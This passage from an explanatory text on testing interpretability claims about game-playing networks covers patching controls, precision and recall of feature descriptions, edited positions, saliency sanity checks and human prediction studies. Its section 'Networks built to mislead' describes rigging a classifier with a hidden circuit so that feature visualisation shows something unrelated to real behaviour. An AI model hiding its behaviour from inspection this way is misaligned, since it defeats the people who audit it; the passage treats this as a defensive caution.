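Unit a appears to account for 80 per cent of the effect, through a connection that is inactive in normal play. Patching in the other direction hints at this, because setting a to 0 on the board with a breaker leaves f at 1. But a genuine backup unit would give the same result. To tell a backup unit from a connection that is never used, a researcher would have to look for recorded positions in which a is active and b is not. If there are none, the connection has no effect on actual play.

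Matched pairs reduce this problem. When two boards differ by only one stone or piece, most of their activations are similar, so the patched values fit their surroundings better than zeros or values from an unrelated game would. Each patched value is also one the network computed on a real input. In the made-up network, however, the score is misleading even though the pair is perfectly matched.

Control patches provide a further check, because if any contradiction were enough to disrupt the network, patching other components should also have large effects. In Leela Zero, patching channel 244 changes as many numbers as patching channel 118 but has only a fifth of the effect. In Leela Chess Zero, patching the third move's destination square had a much larger effect than patching the most influential of the 61 other squares. Setting an attention value to zero is more artificial, because a head's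 attention values for each square normally add up to 1 and are never exactly zero. The best control for that intervention is to remove the other 4,095 values instead, which was a far greater disturbance but did less harm to the correct move.

These controls make a purely accidental effect unlikely, but they don't prove that the network uses the component in the same way in ordinary games. Researchers can test that directly by making a prediction about unaltered runs. For channel 118, they could collect recorded positions with a ladder, sort them by the channel's activation, and check whether the probability of continuing the chase falls as the activation moves towards its value on boards with a breaker. Positions where there is a breaker but the channel does not respond to it would be especially useful, because if the network uses the channel, it should tend to start ladders that fail there.

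## How can one tell whether a description of a feature is right?

A description of a feature is a hypothesis, which an analyst tests by predicting the feature's activations on inputs they have not yet looked at. For example, Du ruled out the name "ladder detector" for Leela Zero's channel 118 by moving a single stone. Checking predictions about photographs or text usually takes people, or a language model in their place. For board games, a program can check many descriptions exactly, because it can work out whether a knight attacks a square or a bishop pins a piece.

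### Counting on 100,000 squares

Suppose an analyst has looked at positions where a chess feature is strongly active, and describes it as "active on squares that one of the mover's knights attacks". A program then checks 100,000 squares from new positions, or about 1,560 boards:

| | Knight attacks the square | No knight attacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
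| Feature inactive | 8,200 | 89,800 | 98,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 1,800 / 2,000 = 90 per cent, and recall is 1,800 / 10,000 = 18 per cent. The base rate, the share of all squares that a knight attacks, is 10 per cent, so knight attacks are nine times as common where the feature is active as on squares overall. Lin and colleagues also used precision and recall for BT4's features.

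As with BT4's feature for squares of the king's colour, precision means little without the base rate, and the right base rate depends on where the feature can be active. Suppose all 2,000 active squares fall within the central sixteen squares of the board, where knights attack 25 per cent of squares. The 90 per cent precision should then be compared with 25 per cent, which lowers the ratio from 9 to 3.6.

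Ratios for different properties aren't comparable, because the highest possible ratio depends on the base rate. It is 10 for a base rate of 10 per cent and 2 for a base rate of 50 per cent. A very rare property can also have a high ratio by accident. If a property holds on only ten of the 100,000 squares and two of those are among the 2,000 active ones, the ratio is 10, based on only two active squares.

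The low recall may mean that the description is too broad. Recall could not have exceeded 20 per cent here, because the feature is active on only 2,000 squares. If the analyst narrows the description to "an opponent's piece that one of the mover's knights attacks", it holds on 1,900 squares, and the feature is active on 1,750 of them. Precision falls slightly, to 87.5 per cent, but recall rises to 92 per cent, so the second description is much better.

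Accuracy, the share of squares on which a description correctly predicts whether the feature is active, is the wrong measure for a sparse feature. The first description is 91.6 per cent accurate, which is lower than the 98 per cent achieved by describing the feature as "never active".

All these figures depend on the cut-off above which the analyst counts the feature as active, and they do not reflect how strong the activations are. If the 200 exceptions include the 50 strongest activations, the description misses something important despite its 90 per cent precision. Computing precision separately for each range of activation strengths would reveal this.

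The squares are also not independent. If they were, the standard error of the precision would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. But if the active squares come from only 40 games, and squares from the same game tend to fit or fail the description together, the error is closer to √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or 4.7 points.

### Edited and mirrored positions

Two descriptions can fit recorded games equally well and still make different predictions about an edited position. Suppose it is White's turn, with a white knight on f3 and a black pawn on e5, and the feature is active on e5. A few edits then separate the likely explanations:

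| Edit | Situation on e5 | Prediction of the narrower description |
|---|---|---|
| Move the knight to c4 | A knight still attacks the pawn | Active |
| Move the knight to d2 | No knight attacks the pawn | Inactive |
| Remove the knight and add a white rook on e1, with the squares between empty | A rook attacks the pawn | Inactive |
| Remove the pawn | A knight attacks an empty square | Inactive |

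If the feature stays active when a rook replaces the knight, it responds to attacked pieces in general. If it stays active after the pawn is removed, the broader description was more accurate. The analyst should also make edits that ought to have no effect, such as moving a distant pawn, because a feature that any change can switch off would pass the second, third and fourth tests.

Mirroring a position tests whether a feature is as general as its description. If the description mentions no particular file, mirroring a position left to right, once neither side can castle, should move the activation to the mirrored square. AlphaZero's rotated board provides a similar test without editing the position, because a king that has castled kingside appears in the input on g1 if it is White's and on b1 if it is Black's. A feature described as "the mover's king has castled kingside" should respond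 to both. If it responds only to g1, it is a detector for one square. In Go, one position gives eight such tests. These tests don't apply to descriptions that name fixed squares, such as Nanda's description of neuron 1393 in Othello-GPT.

### One neuron, three descriptions

A description of a feature can depend as much on the collection of recorded inputs as on the network. The best evidence for this comes from a study of text, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections for the sentences that most activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out objects, such as a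 business card or a walkie-talkie. Each of these three collections, seen alone, would have suggested a clear but different description of the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it contained top examples for a neuron, top examples for a random direction in the layer, or random sentences. Two people judged each set:

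| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Top examples clearly had more in common than random sentences did. But random directions gave readable patterns as often as neurons did, so a readable pattern is not evidence that the network treats a neuron as a unit. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

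Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT groups similar sentences. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one group, so they resemble each other even if the direction has no single meaning. Each collection also covers a different region of activation space. The same could easily happen with board positions, because positions from one opening have many pieces in the same places. An analyst should therefore repeat the search with games from another source, such as online amateur games if the first was grandmaster games, and should also describe a few random directions for comparison.

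Precision can change between sources even when the feature behaves in exactly the same way. In the worked example, the feature is active on 18 per cent of the squares that a knight attacks and on 0.22 per cent of the others. In a collection of endgames where knights attack only 2 per cent of squares, these rates give a precision of

0.18 × 0.02 / (0.18 × 0.02 + 0.0022 × 0.98) ≈ 62 per cent

instead of 90. The analyst should compare the two activation rates across sources before concluding that the description has failed.

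### Would a random network give the same picture?

A saliency map can look sensible merely because it outlines whatever is in the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this with image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. If a method explains what a network has learned, the maps being compared should differ greatly in each test.

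Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave nearly the same maps even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients and input times gradient had intermediate results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute values of the scores remained correlated with the original ones, though the signed scores did not. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps.

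Adebayo and colleagues found that the input's structure dominated the product of input and gradient most strongly when the input was sparse, as with handwritten digits on an empty background. The same is true of boards, where input times gradient marks only pieces, whatever the network has learned.

Including empty squares when correlating two maps of a chess position can make unrelated scores look similar. Suppose a position has 16 pieces, and each piece gets an independent, uniform random score between 0 and 1 in each map, while the 48 empty squares score 0 in both. Across all 64 squares, a quarter of which have pieces, the covariance is ¼ × ¾ × 0.5² ≈ 0.047 and the variance is ¼ × ⅓ − (¼ × ½)² ≈ 0.068, so the correlation is about 0.69. On the 16 occupied squares alone, it averages zero. Comparisons between a trained and a random chess network should use only occupied squares and keep the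 signs.

Researchers dispute the verdict on guided backpropagation, which did well in the Connect Four saliency tournament. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of weight randomisation depend on the data. Its test trains networks to classify different objects in the same image, then checks whether each network's map highlights the right one. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. A similar test for chess would train one network to detect checks to White's king and another to detect checks to Black's, then compare their maps of the same positions.

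### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict the unit's response to a new input. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet. Participants saw example images that produced very high and very low activations in one channel, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the examples were constructed by Olah and colleagues' method, and 92 per cent of the time when the examples were ordinary photographs. Correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs.

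Guessing gives 50 per cent in this task, so the scores are higher than the share of trials in which participants knew the answer. If they knew the answer in a share k of the trials and guessed in the rest, their score would be k + (1 − k)/2. Scores of 82 and 92 per cent would then mean that they knew the answer in 64 and 84 per cent of the trials, respectively.

The two new photographs also came from the extremes of the activation range, which made the task as easy as possible. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses. It also included a slightly harder version for two of the networks, in which the new photographs came from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, with a similar change at the low end. Scores dropped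 sharply when the examples were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were constructed images. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one.

A third experiment is closest to editing a board. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues covered part of a photograph with a square patch in one of two places and asked participants which version would activate a unit more. Participants were right 67 per cent of the time after seeing constructed images, 66 to 67 per cent after seeing other kinds of example, and 60 per cent with no examples. By the formula above, examples raised the share of known answers only from 20 to about 34 per cent.

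These results are about photographs, and not all of them are likely to hold for boards. The drop outside the extremes probably does, because top examples give equally little information about a chess unit's weaker responses. The advantage of recorded over constructed inputs may not, because constructed images look strange, whereas a constructed legal position uses the same pieces as any other. Borowski and colleagues also found that experts did no better than lay people, but this is unlikely to be true of chess patterns such as pins. A version of the experiment for boards would need a condition without examples, as in the patch experiment, because a chess player asked which of two edits matters more would probably choose the one that removes a queen, even without knowing anything about the unit.

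### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's constructed image can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They altered an image classifier by adding a small circuit. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. Let E be a detector that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during activation maximisation. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

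B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E = 1, so B is 0 and A responds to feathers. During activation maximisation, E = 0, so C is 0 and the search produces a doughnut. The researchers added such a circuit for every unit in the last layer, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. In another network, they made the search produce almost the same image for all 512 units of a layer, without changing the accuracy at all. They did this by adding units that activate only when the search has pushed activations beyond the range that photographs produce.

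The first trick would be even easier with a board game. If each input entry x should be 0 or 1, then x(1 − x) is 0 on every real position and positive for any fraction between 0 and 1, so the sum of these terms perfectly separates real positions from the fractional inputs that gradient ascent produces. Searching only legal positions prevents the first trick but not the second, because the search can find legal positions with higher activations than any recorded position.

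Few researchers will face a network that someone has rigged, so the results on an unaltered classifier matter more. Geirhos and colleagues constructed an image for each class and measured how similar its activations at each layer were to those of photographs of that class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The constructed images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity increased only in the last third.

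An analyst can run the same check on a constructed chess position by comparing it with recorded positions that fit the description and with unrelated positions. A low score would suggest that the constructed position activates the unit by an unusual path through the network, but a high score would not prove the description right.

The paper also proves a limit on what can be inferred from maxima. Even if an analyst knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and exactly which inputs produce them, no method can guarantee better predictions for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint of those two activations, unless further assumptions are made. Knowing that the function is monotonic or convex does not help. The proof concerns continuous inputs, but the reason also applies to boards, because two units can have the same highest and lowest activations on the same positions and differ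 on all the others. This is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that pictures usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using constructed images to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Does a feature respond to similar inputs?

Low recall can mean that the description is too broad, or that the feature responds erratically to inputs of the right kind. To separate the two possibilities, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features of a language model without using descriptions. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 texts that activated the feature and asked for ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

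They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check the quality of the generated texts, they asked human raters to judge texts without knowing their origin. The raters found 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it. Most of the failures were therefore not caused by poor texts.

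Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. This fits the worry that large dictionaries split and absorb features. But the study covered only features that were active fairly often and in short extracts. This excluded 79 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoders, and their sensitivity may be quite different.

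For a board feature, a strong player could replace the language model and compose ten positions similar to fifteen that activate the feature, without first writing down a rule. In the worked example, if nine of the ten activate the feature, the first description was too broad. If only two do, either the feature is erratic or the player has missed what the fifteen positions have in common.

### Descriptions from weights

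Another way to check a description is to derive one from the weights, without looking at any activations. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each feature of a language model as having an input side and an output side:

l_E = w_enc · W_Eᵀ

l_U = Norm(w_dec) · W_U

w_enc holds the weights that activate the feature, and w_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the model's running values. W_E contains the model's vector for each input token, and W_U converts the final values into scores for the next token. The first result lists how strongly each token contributes to activating the feature, and the second lists how much the feature raises each token's score. "Norm" is the rescaling the model applies before computing those scores.

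Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a token-level meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24 per cent of features passed in one size of Gemma 2 and 26 per cent in another. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer. The judgements of a language model that was not shown the classifications matched them well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. In samples with equal numbers of passing and failing features, this corresponds to agreement on about 91.5 per cent of them.

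They also removed features during normal runs. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a passing feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable failing feature did. These descriptions therefore predict real effects, but only for a minority of features. The other features may have effects that a list of tokens can't describe, such as directing attention.

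Othello-GPT is the easiest game network to study in this way, because its tokens are moves. Checking the output side can reveal effects that a description based on activations doesn't explain, such as neuron 1393's small boost to playing on an occupied square. In a chess transformer, the output side is harder to read because a move's score depends on the values at two squares. On the input side, the method works directly only in early layers, before the network has mixed information from different squares.

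### Who chooses and who rates?

A researcher who can explain only 5 per cent of 16,384 features still has 819 good examples to choose from. When Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked channels with random ones, participants' scores differed little, so hand-picking was not a serious problem for that image network. It could matter much more for AlphaZero, where McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the factors in later layers. Researchers can avoid the problem by showing a random sample of features or, as Monroe and colleagues did, the first 20 in each layer.

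An analyst who tries many rules for describing a feature may choose one that passed the test by chance, and this error is hard to notice. If 500 useless rules each have a 1 per cent chance of passing, about five will pass. The analyst must therefore report a rule's precision and recall on games that were not used to choose it.

Raters also differ in how readily they see patterns. In the BERT study, the six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. Chess players who expect certain patterns may see them in boards that have nothing in common. One can measure this by mixing sets of top examples with sets of random boards, without telling the raters which is which. The random boards should come from the same openings as the top examples and have similar numbers of pieces, or the raters will recognise them at once.

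Blind rating shows only that people agree about a pattern. In a stricter test, a second player reads the description and predicts which of two new positions activates the feature. This player should not have helped write the description, because someone who did may remember details of the examples that it leaves out.

### A test procedure for one board feature

The tests work best in an order that keeps the final check untouched until the description is fixed:

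1. Choose the feature at random. Set the activation cut-off and divide the recorded games into three groups, so that positions from one game never appear in two groups.
2. In the first group, look at positions from every band of activation, including zero. Write a description that a program can evaluate for any square.
3. Write down some rivals: a broader version, a narrower one, and a simple alternative such as "any opponent's piece in the centre".
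4. Compare them all on the second group, and keep the one with the best balance of precision and recall. If recall is low for all of them, test the feature's sensitivity with newly composed positions.
5. Run the chosen description once on the third group. Report the four counts, precision, recall and the base rate, with precision for each band of activation and an error margin based on the number of games.
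6. Edit at least 50 positions where the feature is active and 50 where it is inactive. Write down the predicted change before running the network, and include edits that should change nothing.
7. Test mirrored positions, and separate the results for White and Black to move. If the description holds on only one side, narrow it and return to step 4 with new games in the third group.
8. Repeat the counts on games from another source, comparing activation rates as well as precision.
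9. Apply steps 2 to 5 to a random direction in the same layer and to a feature from an untrained network. If their descriptions score as well, the result says little about what the network has learned.
10. Have a second player, working blind, use the description to predict activations for new pairs of positions, including pairs with moderate activations.
11. Change the feature's activation inside the network and measure the effect on its moves or evaluation. The earlier steps test what activates the feature, and only this one tests whether the network uses it.
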